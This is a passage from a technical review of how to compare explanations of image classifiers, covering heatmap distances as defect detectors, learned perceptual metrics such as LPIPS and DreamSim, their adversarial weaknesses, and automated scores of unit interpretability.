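Without a warning, people who saw SmoothGrad heatmaps gave the defective classifier a 3 and the sound one a 4, while people who saw no explanation gave both a 4. The heatmaps made people significantly more cautious about the defective classifier, but left the typical participant undecided. A warning didn't change the SmoothGrad ratings. Only people who received both a warning and a concept activation explanation rejected the defective classifier.

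The cause-for-concern SSIM for SmoothGrad on dogs was 0.41. By the rule of thumb, the two networks' heatmaps were only weakly similar, which should have made the defect fairly easy to notice, yet people didn't reject the classifier. The study can't show whether SSIM predicts human detection, because it included only one heatmap method. A better test would also show people heatmaps from Guided Backpropagation, which had an SSIM of 0.64, and check whether they miss the defect more often. The tasks also differ, because SSIM compares two heatmaps, while participants judged a classifier.

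A more obvious signal seems to help people detect the defect. In the 2020 study, Adebayo and colleagues asked 54 people to rate classifiers that relied on the whole background. With gradients and with SmoothGrad, the median rating was 2 for the defective classifier and 4 for a sound one. With integrated gradients, it was 3 for both. Most participants noticed that the heatmap did not highlight the part they expected, but some still recommended the classifier.

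### Reading a distance as a detector

An average SSIM cannot show how often a distance would catch a defect. That takes a detection rate and a false-alarm rate, which a researcher can measure as follows:

1. Train several defective models from different random starts, and confirm with the spurious score that they rely on the signal.
2. Train several sound models on images where the signal appears equally often in every class, so that the two kinds of model differ in reliance and not merely in exposure to the signal.
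3. Form defective pairs, each with one sound and one defective model, and harmless pairs, each with two sound models.
4. Compute the distance for every pair with the same explanation method and images, once without the signal and once with it.
5. Choose a cut-off on some of the pairs, then count how many of the remaining defective and harmless pairs exceed it.

This invented example compares ten pairs of each kind on untagged X-rays, using two measures. One is SSIM. The other divides each heatmap into blocks and records the largest change, in percentage points, in any block's share of the total score.

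| Invented data | Harmless pairs | Defective pairs |
|---|---|---|
| SSIM | 0.30, 0.33, 0.35, 0.36, 0.38, 0.40, 0.41, 0.43, 0.45, 0.49 | 0.28, 0.31, 0.33, 0.34, 0.36, 0.37, 0.39, 0.41, 0.44, 0.47 |
| Largest block change | 1.0, 1.2, 1.3, 1.5, 1.6, 1.8, 1.9, 2.1, 2.4, 3.1 | 1.7, 2.2, 2.6, 2.9, 3.3, 3.6, 3.8, 4.1, 4.5, 5.0 |

The average SSIM of the defective pairs is 0.37, the same as for plain gradients on hands in the real experiment. But the harmless pairs average 0.39, so the low value has little to do with the defect.

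| Rule for raising an alarm | Defects detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| SSIM below 0.50 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| SSIM below 0.40 | 7 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| SSIM below 0.32 | 2 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Block change above 2.5 | 8 of 10 | 1 of 10 |

ROC-AUC summarises performance across all cut-offs. Here it is the chance that a random defective pair scores as more different than a random harmless pair. It is 0.60 for SSIM and 0.91 for the block measure. But ten pairs are too few for a firm estimate, since one false alarm in ten is compatible with a true false-alarm rate anywhere from under 1 per cent to about 44 per cent.

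A good detector can still raise mostly false alarms if defects are rare. Suppose 10 of 1,000 models are defective, and a distance flags 80 per cent of the defective models and 10 per cent of the sound ones. It then flags 8 defective models and 99 sound ones, so only about 7 per cent of its alarms are correct.

### Varying the strength of the defect

Some newer tests vary how strongly a model relies on the signal, so they also show whether a measure responds in proportion to that reliance. In *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations*, Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues (2025) trained networks to recognise blond hair from 10,000 photographs in which nearly all the blond people were women and nearly all the others were men. They also trained networks to recognise a lung condition from chest X-rays in which the condition was similarly linked to sex.

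Their method compares the network under test with two others, a reference trained on balanced data and a network trained to predict sex. It divides each heatmap into blocks, ranks the blocks by average importance, and takes each block's median rank over all images. It then correlates the ranks of the tested network with those of the sex predictor, after removing what each shares with the reference. This partial correlation was 0.76 to 0.97 for the biased networks. As the researchers raised the share of counterexamples to 40 per cent, the partial correlation fell towards zero for X-rays and became negative for faces. A direct correlation between the tested network and the sex predictor changed less.

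The third network makes it possible to tell whether the tested network has moved towards a particular shortcut, whereas an ordinary distance measures only how far it has moved. Achara and colleagues also checked that the blocks affected the network's behaviour. When they reduced the influence of the implicated areas in one face classifier, its accuracy on the worst-served group rose from 21 to 75 per cent, while a shuffled map left it at 21. The gains on chest X-rays were small or absent. The method needs roughly aligned images and labels for the suspected attribute, so it can only test for shortcuts that someone already suspects.

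*Hide and Seek* (2026) plants a shortcut at four strengths and measures how much importance an explanation gives to the real concepts in an image. This importance should fall as the classifier relies more on the shortcut and becomes less accurate on clean images. The correlation between this importance and accuracy on clean images was 0.85 on one dataset and 0.82 on another.

Researchers don't have to train every model for such tests themselves. *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (2025) introduces 130 object recognition models with 18 kinds of planted reliance, such as reliance on an object's colour or background. A setting controls the strength of each kind. The reliance in these models is engineered, so a distance that works on them also needs testing on shortcuts that networks learn from data.

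Similar tests exist for backdoors. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) describes classifiers that learn to tell clean models from backdoored ones by their importance scores. In a round where the models under test were detectors of malicious PDF files, these classifiers reached a ROC-AUC of up to 0.99. According to the report, the approach may not suit object detection or image segmentation, where triggers usually leave no clear trace in the scores.

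## Image distances trained on human similarity judgments

Standard formulas often fail to match people's judgments of which heatmaps are alike, but Xia and colleagues showed with their network that a program can learn such judgments from examples. Perceptual distances apply the same idea to ordinary images. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric* (Zhang, Isola and colleagues, 2018) introduced LPIPS, which became the most widely used of these distances. Whether LPIPS suits explanations depends partly on which images people judged for its training data and what question they answered about them.

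### How LPIPS works

The pretrained network in LPIPS is usually an image classifier, such as AlexNet or VGG. Each of its convolutional layers covers the image with a grid of positions and produces a list of numbers at each position, one for every feature (or channel) in the layer. The calculation has five steps:

1. Run both images through the network and record the activations of several layers (five in AlexNet).
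2. At each position, divide the list of activations by its length, so that the squares of its entries add up to 1.
3. Subtract one image's list from the other's.
4. Multiply the difference in each channel by that channel's weight, then square the results and add them up.
5. Average these totals over all the positions in a layer, then add up the averages for all the layers.

As a formula, this is

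d(x, x′) = Σₗ 1/(HₗWₗ) Σᵢ ‖wₗ ⊙ (yₗᵢ − y′ₗᵢ)‖²,

where yₗᵢ and y′ₗᵢ are the two normalised lists at position i of layer l, Hₗ and Wₗ are the height and width of the layer's grid, wₗ is the list of channel weights, and ⊙ means multiplying channel by channel.

Suppose a layer has two channels, each with a weight of 1, and the activations at one position are (3, 4) for one image and (4, 3) for the other. After normalisation they become (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.6), so this position contributes 0.04 + 0.04 = 0.08. If the second image's activations were (6, 8) instead, the contribution would be zero, because normalisation removes the overall strength of the activations. LPIPS has this invariance whatever its weights are.

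In the standard version, human judgments determine only the channel weights, and the network stays fixed. AlexNet has 1,152 such weights. Zhang and colleagues did not allow negative weights, because a larger difference in a feature should never make two images count as more alike. After fitting, about half of the weights were zero, including 80 per cent of those in the first layer but only 28 per cent of those in the last. LPIPS with AlexNet therefore ignores most of the simple features that the early layers compute.

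### The judgments behind it

Zhang and colleagues collected most of their data with a forced-choice task. Participants saw a 64-by-64-pixel patch of a photograph and two distorted versions of it, and chose the version closer to the original. They spent about three seconds on each choice and made about 484,000 choices. Some distortions were artificial, such as noise, blur, colour changes, compression and small shifts. Others came from real programs that enlarge, deblur or colourise images, or fill in missing video frames. To fit the weights, the researchers trained a small extra network to predict people's choices from the two LPIPS distances, and adjusted the weights to improve its predictions.

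Participants in this task can decide what to compare, such as colour or sharpness, so the researchers added a second task that measures just-noticeable differences. People saw two patches for one second each, with a quarter-second gap, and said whether they were the same. This question has a correct answer, and a good distance should be smallest for the pairs that people most often confuse. Across many networks, scores on the two tasks correlated at 0.93, so the forced choices reflect more than personal preference.

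A metric's score on the forced-choice task is the average share of people who made the same choice as the metric. Random guessing would score 0.5 on average. If four out of five people choose the left patch, a metric that also chooses it scores 0.8. A randomly chosen person's expected score is lower, at 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68, because one person in five chooses the other patch. A metric can therefore score higher than the human figure in the table.

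| Agreement with people (%) | Artificial distortions | Real programs | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| L2 | 68.9 | 60.3 | 63.2 |
| SSIM | 69.7 | 59.8 | 63.1 |
| Network with random weights | 70.6 | 61.1 | 64.3 |
| AlexNet features, all channels equal | 76.8 | 65.0 | 68.9 |
| LPIPS with AlexNet | 78.7 | 65.3 | 69.8 |
| People | 82.6 | 69.5 | 73.9 |

Most of the improvement over L2 comes from features that AlexNet learned to recognise objects. Fitting the weights to human judgments added only 0.9 points overall, and 0.3 on the output of real programs. Fitting the whole network raised its score to 80.6 on artificial distortions but lowered it to 64.3 on real programs. The network had learned more about particular distortions from the human data than about similarity in general.

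*PerceptNet* (2019) found a similar problem between datasets. Networks trained on Zhang and colleagues' data did poorly on older datasets with fewer kinds of distortion, and networks trained on the older datasets did poorly on the newer one.

The averages also mix clear cases with near ties. Ghildyal and Liu (2023), in *Attacking Perceptual Similarity Metrics*, kept only the 12,227 comparisons on which everyone made the same choice. On these, LPIPS agreed with people 92.4 per cent of the time, compared with 80.8 per cent for SSIM and 79.7 per cent for L2. LPIPS is therefore a good guide to clear differences between distorted photographs, and even L2 is usually right.

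### DreamSim and whole images

Zhang and colleagues chose small patches partly so that people would judge low-level appearance instead of what the image showed. Their data therefore contain little about pose, layout or the number of objects. In *DreamSim*, Fu, Tamir and colleagues (2023) collected judgments about such differences. They used an image generator to make 100,000 sets of three images, each set from one short prompt naming a category. People chose which of two images was more like the third, over as many as ten rounds, and the researchers dropped any set on which people disagreed. This left 20,019 sets, each with at least six unanimous votes.

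DreamSim runs an image through three large networks, DINO, CLIP and OpenCLIP, and joins their outputs into one list of numbers. DINO learned from images without labels, while CLIP and OpenCLIP learned from images with captions. The distance between two images is 1 minus the cosine similarity of their lists. Fu and colleagues fine-tuned less than 1 per cent of the networks' parameters, aiming to make the image that people judged more similar to a reference at least 0.05 closer to it than the alternative.

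DreamSim agreed with people on 96.2 per cent of the test sets. LPIPS did worse on these sets than DINO or OpenCLIP, even before those two models were fine-tuned. DreamSim's score is not comparable with the 69.8 per cent for LPIPS on its own data. The DreamSim researchers had removed about four fifths of their original sets, mostly because people disagreed about them, so a perfect metric would score 100 per cent on the remaining sets.

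A distance can improve on L2 without using a large network. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Linear Prediction as a Perceptual Metric* (2023) describes one that needs no training data and performs competitively with learned metrics on Zhang and colleagues' patches. Doing well on those patches is therefore weak evidence that a metric has learned anything specific about human vision.

### Which networks match people best

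Most of the benefit comes from the underlying features, so the choice of network matters. Zhang and colleagues found that networks with better features for classification also tended to match human judgments better, with a correlation of 0.64. Fu and colleagues cite later work in which stronger computer vision features eventually stopped bringing closer agreement with people. The most accurate classifier may therefore not be the best basis for a perceptual distance.

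In *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative*, Chang Ortega, Le Lan and colleagues (2026) tested whether the training objective explains the differences. Because networks usually differ in several ways at once, the researchers kept the architecture and data fixed and trained 11 versions that weighted two objectives differently, one discriminative (predicting an image's label) and one generative (learning which images are probable). They compared the networks with people on six tests, including both of Zhang and colleagues' tasks. On every test, the network that matched people most closely was trained on a mixture of the two objectives, often in roughly equal parts.

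The consistency is less striking than it sounds, because nine of the 11 networks were mixtures. If the scores were random and the tests independent, mixtures would win all six tests about 30 per cent of the time. The winners also tended to cluster near the middle of the scale, which is better evidence.

One of the six tests, which is more directly relevant to explanations, compared networks' heatmaps with the areas of photographs that people had clicked on as useful for recognising the object. The best match again came from a mixture. This is evidence about whether a network relies on the same areas as people, but it doesn't show whether the network's features would make a good distance between two heatmaps.

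### Invisible changes and false matches

Distances built on neural networks share the networks' vulnerability to adversarial attacks, which are small changes to an input designed to alter the output. Ghildyal and Liu tested this vulnerability on their 12,227 clear-cut comparisons. They took the distorted patch that a metric ranked closer to the original and calculated which way to change each pixel to increase the metric's distance. They then changed every pixel slightly in that direction, stopping when the other patch ranked closer or after 30 steps. No pixel changed by more than 0.03 on a scale from −1 to 1, which is about four of the 256 brightness levels in an ordinary image.

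The table shows how many correct rankings this attack reversed. The last column gives the agreement that would remain if an attacker reversed every correct ranking they could and left the wrong ones unchanged.

| Metric | Agreement before (%) | Correct rankings reversed (%) | Agreement after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| L2 | 79.7 | 24 | 60.5 |
| SSIM | 80.8 | 54 | 37.5 |
| LPIPS with AlexNet | 92.4 | 78 | 20.4 |
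| LPIPS with VGG | 89.8 | 88 | 10.5 |
| DISTS | 91.3 | 21 | 72.4 |

L2 has a built-in advantage here, because changing every pixel slightly can only change L2 slightly. DISTS was also fairly robust, although it is based on a network. It compares overall statistics of the features in each image instead of their values position by position. But DISTS did much worse when the attack could change a single pixel by a large amount. That attack reversed 67 per cent of its correct rankings, compared with 82 per cent for LPIPS with AlexNet, 43 per cent for L2 and 18 per cent for SSIM.

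Ghildyal and Liu checked by eye that the changes were invisible, but did not ask participants to judge the altered patches. This is reasonable for the 30-step attack but less convincing for the single-pixel attack, since one bright dot on a 64-by-64-pixel patch may well be noticeable.

Switching to a second learned metric doesn't fully solve the problem. Ghildyal and Liu moved pixels slightly to fool LPIPS with AlexNet, added the brightness attack, and tested the images on other metrics. At the strongest setting, the images reversed 43 per cent of the correct rankings by LPIPS with VGG and 33 per cent of those by DISTS, although Ghildyal and Liu had used neither metric to make the images. Agreement between two learned metrics is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between two unrelated measures.

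In *E-LPIPS*, Kettunen, Härkönen and Lehtinen (2019) showed that LPIPS can miss large differences between images and exaggerate small ones. To demonstrate the first failure, they measured the LPIPS distance between a photograph and a slightly noisy copy. They then changed the photograph towards a completely different picture, keeping its LPIPS distance from the original no greater than the noisy copy's. Across 30 photographs, the changed images looked wildly different from the originals, and their L2 distance from the originals was on average 15 to 16 times that of the noisy copies.

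To produce a false difference, they maximized the LPIPS distance while allowing only a small L2 change. With VGG, the LPIPS distance between a photograph and its almost identical copy was 3.1 times the average distance between two different photographs from the same collection.

DreamSim is also vulnerable to small image changes, despite its much larger networks. In *LipSim*, Ghazanfari, Araujo and colleagues (2023) changed only the reference image in each of DreamSim's test sets. They first limited the L2 size of the change to 0.5. Spread evenly over a 224 by 224 colour image with values from 0 to 1, a change of that size would shift each value by about a third of one brightness level. Agreement with people fell from 96.2 to 46.3 per cent, which is worse than guessing. With a limit of 2.0, it fell to 0.9 per cent.

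These attacks matter even when nobody is trying to deceive an auditor. Kettunen and colleagues point out that training an image program to minimise a perceptual distance can exploit the same weaknesses. If researchers trained an explanation method to keep its heatmaps stable by LPIPS, the training might produce heatmaps that look different but have a small LPIPS distance between them. Feature visualisations also come from optimisation against a network, so they could contain faint patterns that affect a related network far more than a person.

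### Shifts, crops and blur

As with heatmaps, shifting an image by one pixel can produce a large L2 distance even though nobody would notice the shift. Blurring, by contrast, can change an image's appearance considerably while the L2 distance stays small.

In *Benchmarking Image Similarity Metrics for Novel View Synthesis Applications*, Wickrema, Leary and colleagues (2025) cropped 1, 2, 5 or 10 pixels from every edge of about 2,000 photographs and compared the cropped images with the originals. DreamSim changed the least. SSIM fell sharply after a crop of a few pixels, as did PSNR, a rescaled version of squared pixel distance.

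Wickrema and colleagues also applied 12 kinds of damage to pictures of buildings, at 20 levels of severity. When they blurred the pictures, the similarity scores from SSIM, PSNR and LPIPS dropped steeply at the lowest levels and then stayed roughly constant, so these metrics hardly distinguished a slight blur from a heavy one. DreamSim's score declined gradually. Some of the difference in steepness may come from converting every metric to a scale from 0 to 1. The researchers also assumed, without asking participants, that people would consider the small crops unimportant and the heavier damage worse.

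Changing the network's structure can make LPIPS less sensitive to shifts. Ghildyal and Liu had earlier designed a shift-tolerant version, ST-LPIPS, which they included in their test of transferred attacks. With both metrics using VGG, the attacks at the strongest setting reversed 23 per cent of ST-LPIPS's correct rankings, compared with 43 per cent for ordinary LPIPS. ST-LPIPS also agreed with people slightly more than ordinary LPIPS did on this test before the attack.

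### Robust versions and their price

Researchers have proposed several ways to make perceptual distances harder to fool, with very different drawbacks. Kettunen and colleagues' E-LPIPS computes LPIPS repeatedly on randomly shifted, flipped, shrunk and recoloured copies of the two images, and averages the results. An attack therefore has to work under almost every transformation at once. The distance is still sensitive to flips and colour changes between the two images, because both get the same transformation each time.

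E-LPIPS reduced the damage from both of their attacks. The false matches were 3 times as far from the original as the noisy copy, instead of about 16 times. In the other attack, the distance between nearly identical images reached 0.63 times the average between different photographs, instead of 3.1 times. Its agreement with people was 69.2 per cent, slightly higher than the 68.7 per cent for the ordinary LPIPS with VGG it was based on. It takes more computing time, because a precise result needs at least 300 repetitions.

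A different approach is to include adversarial images when fitting the metric to human judgments. Ghazanfari, Garg and colleagues (2023) did this in *R-LPIPS* and reported results for six groups of distortions. Without an attack, average agreement with human judgments was 69.8 per cent for LPIPS and 69.2 per cent for R-LPIPS. The largest drop was for traditional distortions such as noise and blur, from 74.6 to 70.9 per cent. When one of the two distorted patches was attacked, the averages were 59.9 per cent for LPIPS and 62.4 per cent for R-LPIPS, so the extra training prevented less than a third of the loss of agreement caused by the attack.

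R-LPIPS did better when the researchers measured the size of the distance instead of the ranking. They changed each photograph by at most 0.05 per pixel to make its LPIPS distance from the original as large as possible. Almost all the distances exceeded 0.5, the level above which earlier work suggests that people can see a difference. When they maximized the R-LPIPS distance in the same way, it stayed well below 0.5. R-LPIPS would help an auditor more in judging whether two images differ noticeably than in ranking several images.

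LipSim provides a mathematical guarantee. Ghazanfari and colleagues built it from layers that can never increase the L2 distance between two inputs, and trained it first to imitate DreamSim and then on DreamSim's human data. If someone changes one image by δ, the distance can change by at most the L2 size of δ:

|d(x + δ, x′) − d(x, x′)| ≤ ‖δ‖₂.

LipSim agreed with people 72.2 per cent of the time under the attack that reduced DreamSim's agreement to 0.9 per cent. Without an attack, however, LipSim disagreed with people on about one set in seven (85.6 per cent agreement), compared with about one in 26 for DreamSim (96.2 per cent agreement).

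LipSim's guarantee is also weaker than its measured performance. Ghazanfari and colleagues could prove that the ranking would be correct and stable under changes of up to 0.42 for only 11 per cent of the sets, but LipSim still agreed with people on 82.9 per cent after an actual attack of size 0.5. Training with a larger margin raised the proven share to 23 per cent but lowered agreement without an attack to 82.9 per cent.

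### Alike in what respect?

Similarity depends on what people are comparing, a more basic problem that would affect even a distance nobody could fool. Zhang and colleagues ask whether a red circle is more like a red square or a blue circle. The answer depends on whether colour or shape matters, so no single number can be right in both cases. They reduced the problem by using small patches, and Fu and colleagues did so by keeping only unanimous judgments. Both choices made the data cleaner but left out many of the cases where the answer changes with what people compare.

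In July 2026, Wang, Nitzan and colleagues published a dataset of these cases in *The Many Senses of Visual Similarity*. It contains about 1.04 million votes on 24,342 sets of three generated images. People chose the odd one out in each set for one aspect at a time, such as colour, pose, lighting or background. Each set has about ten aspects on average, and five people judged each aspect.

Suppose images A and B share a colour, and B and C share a pose. The odd one out is C when judging by colour and A when judging by pose. LPIPS and DreamSim don't take into account which attribute is being judged, so they pick the same image both times and must be wrong at least once. The table shows how often each metric's choice matched that of a randomly chosen participant. The last row shows the chance that two participants agreed.

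| Method | Agreement (%) |
|---|---|
| Guessing | 33.3 |
| LPIPS | 46.2 |
| DreamSim | 50.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, told the aspect | 58.4 |
| Wang and colleagues' metric, told the aspect | 64.7 |
| People | 67.5 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro was the best of the existing models the researchers tested, though newer models may do better. Their metric, TPIPS, is an image-and-text model that they fine-tuned on the new votes. It also came closer to the human level than existing models did on the output of 17 image programs left out of its training, but it was still 10 points short.

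Neither LPIPS nor DreamSim takes as input the aspect people were judging, so their scores show how much a single overall distance loses when the aspect matters. The scores do not show that the metrics' features are poor. Naming the aspect does not remove the problem entirely. When Wang and colleagues used TPIPS to compare images by the number of objects, it still scored a pair of ducks as more similar to other pairs of ducks than to pairs of other things.

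People also differ in what they consider important. In *CLPIPS*, Trinh, Rothenberger and colleagues (2026) asked 20 people to recreate pictures with an image generator and then rank their attempts by resemblance to the target. Refitting only the weights of LPIPS to these rankings significantly improved its agreement with them. The underlying features stayed the same, so some of the original disagreement came from how LPIPS weighted them. Adjusting the weights for a particular task may therefore be enough in some cases, and it requires far less data than training a new metric.

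How similar two explanations are often depends on which aspect is compared. Two heatmaps may highlight the same parts of a hand but differ in whether they highlight a hospital tag. An auditor who suspects that the model relies on the tag could use a metric such as TPIPS to compare that area, but one without that suspicion would not know which aspect to name. Wang and colleagues suggest that their metric could help systems that automatically describe features inside neural networks, but they did not test this use.

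### Using these distances on explanations

Apparently no one has published a test of whether LPIPS or DreamSim agrees with people about which heatmaps look alike. Muzellec and colleagues found a correlation of 0.51 between LPIPS and L2 on heatmaps, which shows that the choice between them matters but not which is closer to human judgment. Xia and colleagues' network learned to match people's judgments of gaze maps, but it learned from comparisons of those maps rather than from photographs.

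Evidence from synthetic images is somewhat more relevant to feature visualisations. Fu and colleagues trained DreamSim on generated images and found that it also worked well on real photographs. Researchers have also used DreamSim as a stand-in for people judging what a unit responds to. *Learning a Maximum Entropy Model for Visual Textures using Diffusion* (Zhao and Simoncelli, 2026) used DreamSim to score synthetic textures, which resemble some feature visualisations in their repeated patterns. By that score, the paper's model with 512 statistics was as good as or better than an older one with about 177,000. This extends the use of DreamSim to unusual images but doesn't test it, because the researchers used the scores to evaluate the texture models and didn't compare the scores with participants' judgments.

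Results from photographs may not carry over to heatmaps, for several reasons. An image network can process a heatmap only after its scores are converted to colours. Changing from grey to a blue-to-red scale can change the LPIPS distance even though the scores are the same. A fair comparison therefore needs the same colour scale and score limits for both heatmaps.

Heatmaps are also often faint over large areas. In the earlier example, activations of (3, 4) and (4, 3) contributed 0.08 to the LPIPS distance. Activations of (0.003, 0.004) and (0.004, 0.003) would contribute the same amount, because normalisation scales them up. Faint background differences could therefore count as much as differences in the highlighted areas. SSIM has the opposite weakness, since it can treat unrelated faint areas as nearly identical. The size of the effect on LPIPS depends on the network, because even a blank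 area usually produces some activation.

Perceptual distances can also miss a small spurious signal. LPIPS averages over all positions, so it dilutes a small hospital tag much as pixel distances do. Deeper layers spread the tag's influence over a wider area, but most positions would still show no difference. Fu and colleagues found that DreamSim depends more on an image's foreground than on its background, and Wickrema and colleagues confirmed this by damaging each part separately in about 500 photographs. People have a similar bias, which helps DreamSim predict their judgments, but in an audit this bias could make a tag in the corner count for even less.

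The forced-choice task would transfer easily to explanations. Researchers could show people one model's heatmap as a reference and ask which of two others is more like it, then check how often LPIPS, DreamSim, SSIM and L2 place the same heatmap closer to the reference. To find out whether the distances also reflect what people conclude, they could ask a second group which two heatmaps suggest that their models rely on the same evidence. Including models with a planted tag would show whether people and distances miss the same defects.

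## Comparing pictures of what a unit responds to

A heatmap explains a network's output for one image, whereas a picture of what a unit responds to is meant to explain the unit's behaviour in general. A distance between two such pictures could help show that fine-tuning has changed a unit, or that two networks have learned the same feature, but only if the pictures reliably indicate what the units do.

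### Two kinds of picture and one test

To find natural pictures for a unit, a researcher runs a large collection of images through the network and keeps those that activate the unit most. In a convolutional network, a unit usually means a whole channel, and its activation is the average over all positions in the image. A synthetic picture, or feature visualisation, usually starts as random noise, which a program adjusts to increase the unit's activation. The result tends to look noisy, so researchers add rules that favour natural-looking images. Two feature visualisations of the same unit can therefore look different because of these rules or the starting noise.

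Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, tested how well natural and synthetic pictures help people predict a unit's activation. Participants saw pictures that activate a unit strongly next to pictures that activate it weakly, then chose which of two new photographs also activated it strongly. They were right 92 per cent of the time with natural pictures, 82 per cent with synthetic ones, and close to 50 per cent without either. With only one strongly activating picture, accuracy was 73 per cent for natural pictures and 65 per cent for synthetic ones. People who already knew the technique did no better than beginners.

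Synthetic pictures helped less when people had to predict the effect of an intervention. In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, Zimmermann (2021) asked participants to predict how covering a patch of a photograph, such as a dog's head, would change a unit's activation. They were right 68 per cent of the time with feature visualisations and 60 per cent without pictures. Simpler kinds of picture helped about as much as feature visualisations.

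In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) extended the two-photograph test to 767 units in nine networks. Natural pictures were more helpful than synthetic ones in every network where they tested both. For two networks, they also made the test harder by choosing the new photographs from around the 99th percentile of the unit's activations instead of the very top. Accuracy dropped sharply with natural pictures and fell close to chance with synthetic ones. Both kinds of picture therefore mainly describe a unit's most extreme responses.

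People can also pass this test without understanding what activates the unit. If all the weakly activating pictures show maize, for example, a participant can reject the photograph of maize. In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) replaced the strongly activating pictures with ones from the middle of the unit's ranking, which reveal little about the unit. Participants still chose correctly 60.0 per cent of the time for a ResNet-50 and 53.6 per cent for a vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches.

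The ResNet-50 originally scored higher than the transformer, at 83 per cent against 80. Measured from these new baselines, the transformer does better, scoring about 26 points above its baseline, compared with 23 for the ResNet-50. That reversal is tentative because each baseline is uncertain by about two points, but the higher baselines show that a raw score of 60 per cent may reflect no understanding.

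### Replacing the participants with LPIPS

Human tests are expensive (the nine-network study cost about $12,000), so *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues, 2023) replaces the participants with an image metric. A program compares each of the two new photographs with the nine natural images that most activate the unit, keeps each photograph's highest similarity, and chooses the photograph with the higher value. The researchers ran it with LPIPS on the same questions that people had answered about a ResNet-50.

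They measured agreement with people's choices by AUC (the ROC-AUC used earlier for defect detectors), the chance that a random positive case scores higher than a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5. Suppose LPIPS favours the left photograph by 0.10, 0.04 and 0.01 on three questions where people chose the left, and by 0.03, −0.02 and −0.06 on three where they chose the right. Pairing each value in the first group with each in the second gives nine pairs. The value from the first group is higher in eight of them, so the AUC is 8/9, or about 0.89.

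The AUC for LPIPS reached 0.71 for units in the early layers of the ResNet-50 and was lower for later layers. Early units tend to respond to colours and textures, and later ones to objects or their parts. Much of the decline is probably because LPIPS compares features position by position, so two photographs of the same kind of dog in different poses can be far apart.

Klindt and colleagues also tried a simpler colour similarity, which compares the average colour of two images, and a more abstract label similarity, which is 1 if the images belong to the same category and 0 otherwise. They used all three measures on an early layer of a network trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small images in ten categories, and measured how often the program chose the photograph that activated the unit more. They compared single units with directions that combine many units, which they found by clustering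 similar activations.

By all three measures, the program predicted activations better for the combined directions than for single units. The improvement was largest for colour, smaller for LPIPS and smallest for labels. This suggests that the early layer encodes colour more clearly than category. It doesn't show which measure best matches human judgements, because Klindt and colleagues compared only LPIPS with people's choices. Label similarity is also very coarse. If a unit's nine top images cover five of the ten categories, every photograph from those five categories gets the same score.

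The combined directions also did better than single units in networks with random weights. So a set of top images can look coherent even when the network has learned nothing, much as some heatmaps change little when a network's weights are scrambled.

### DreamSim and individual units

Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel (2024), in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, switched to DreamSim, which uses newer networks fitted to judgments of whole images. Their Machine Interpretability Score also uses the weakly activating pictures. Let q⁺ and q⁻ be the new photographs with high and low activation, E⁺ and E⁻ the sets of nine strongly and nine weakly activating pictures, and s the average DreamSim similarity between a photograph and a set. The estimated probability of a correct choice is

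p = σ(α[(s(q⁺, E⁺) − s(q⁺, E⁻)) − (s(q⁻, E⁺) − s(q⁻, E⁻))]),

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns any number into a probability and α controls how fast p rises. The score is the average of p over 20 pairs of photographs.

The paper gives α as 0.16, fitted to 5 per cent of the units with human scores. The square bracket must be divided by this value. The bracket is at most 4, so multiplying it by 0.16 would keep every probability below 0.66, yet some units score about 0.99. Suppose q⁺ has a similarity of 0.60 to the strong set and 0.30 to the weak set, and q⁻ has similarities of 0.35 and 0.45. The bracket is then 0.30 − (−0.10) = 0.40, and dividing it by 0.16 gives 2.5, which corresponds to a probability of 0.92.

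The table shows how closely the scores from three metrics correlated with the human results from the nine-network study.

| Metric | Individual units | Network averages |
|---|---|---|
| LPIPS | 0.50 | 0.98 |
| DISTS | 0.70 | 0.99 |
| DreamSim | 0.80 | 0.98 |

All three metrics work equally well for comparing whole networks, because averaging over many units cancels most of the errors. For individual units, DreamSim is clearly best. Its correlation is close to 0.82, the estimated maximum given that only about 30 people judged each unit. An auditor who wants to know whether a particular unit has changed therefore has good reason to prefer DreamSim.

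Zimmermann and colleagues also tested the score on units that no one had rated before. For each of two networks, they selected the 42 units with the highest scores and the 42 with the lowest, and had 236 people take the two-photograph test. The human and machine results correlated at 0.85. Choosing only extreme units makes a high correlation easier to get, but people found the low-scoring units harder than randomly chosen ones and the high-scoring units easier.

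The score has the same weakness as the human test. Suppose the strongly activating pictures are useless, so both photographs have a similarity of 0.30 to them. Suppose also that q⁻ has a similarity of 0.45 to the weakly activating pictures and q⁺ only 0.25. The bracket is then 0.20 and the probability is 0.78, entirely through elimination. Klindt and colleagues' version avoids this problem because it uses only the strongly activating pictures.

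### Features in newer networks

Colin and colleagues designed two tasks that participants couldn't solve by ruling out wrong answers. In one, participants clicked where they expected a feature to activate in a new photograph. In the other, they described the feature in a sentence. Each explanation combined a synthetic picture, nine natural pictures and heatmaps showing where the feature was active, so the results don't show how much the synthetic and natural pictures each contributed. The features came from sparse autoencoders instead of single units.

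The study compared four foundation models with two transformers trained on labelled images. Foundation models learn from large general collections of data and are used as a basis for many tasks. The study analysed about 13,400 responses from 377 people. A localisation score of 50 is chance level, and agreement is the average similarity between different people's descriptions of the same feature.

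| Network | Localisation | Agreement | Confidence (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B (labelled images) | 86.0 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| ViT-S (labelled images, smaller) | 80.3 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| CLIP | 79.7 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| DINOv3 | 79.6 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| SigLIP | 71.4 | 0.443 | 3.38 |
| DINOv2 | 71.0 | 0.433 | 3.68 |

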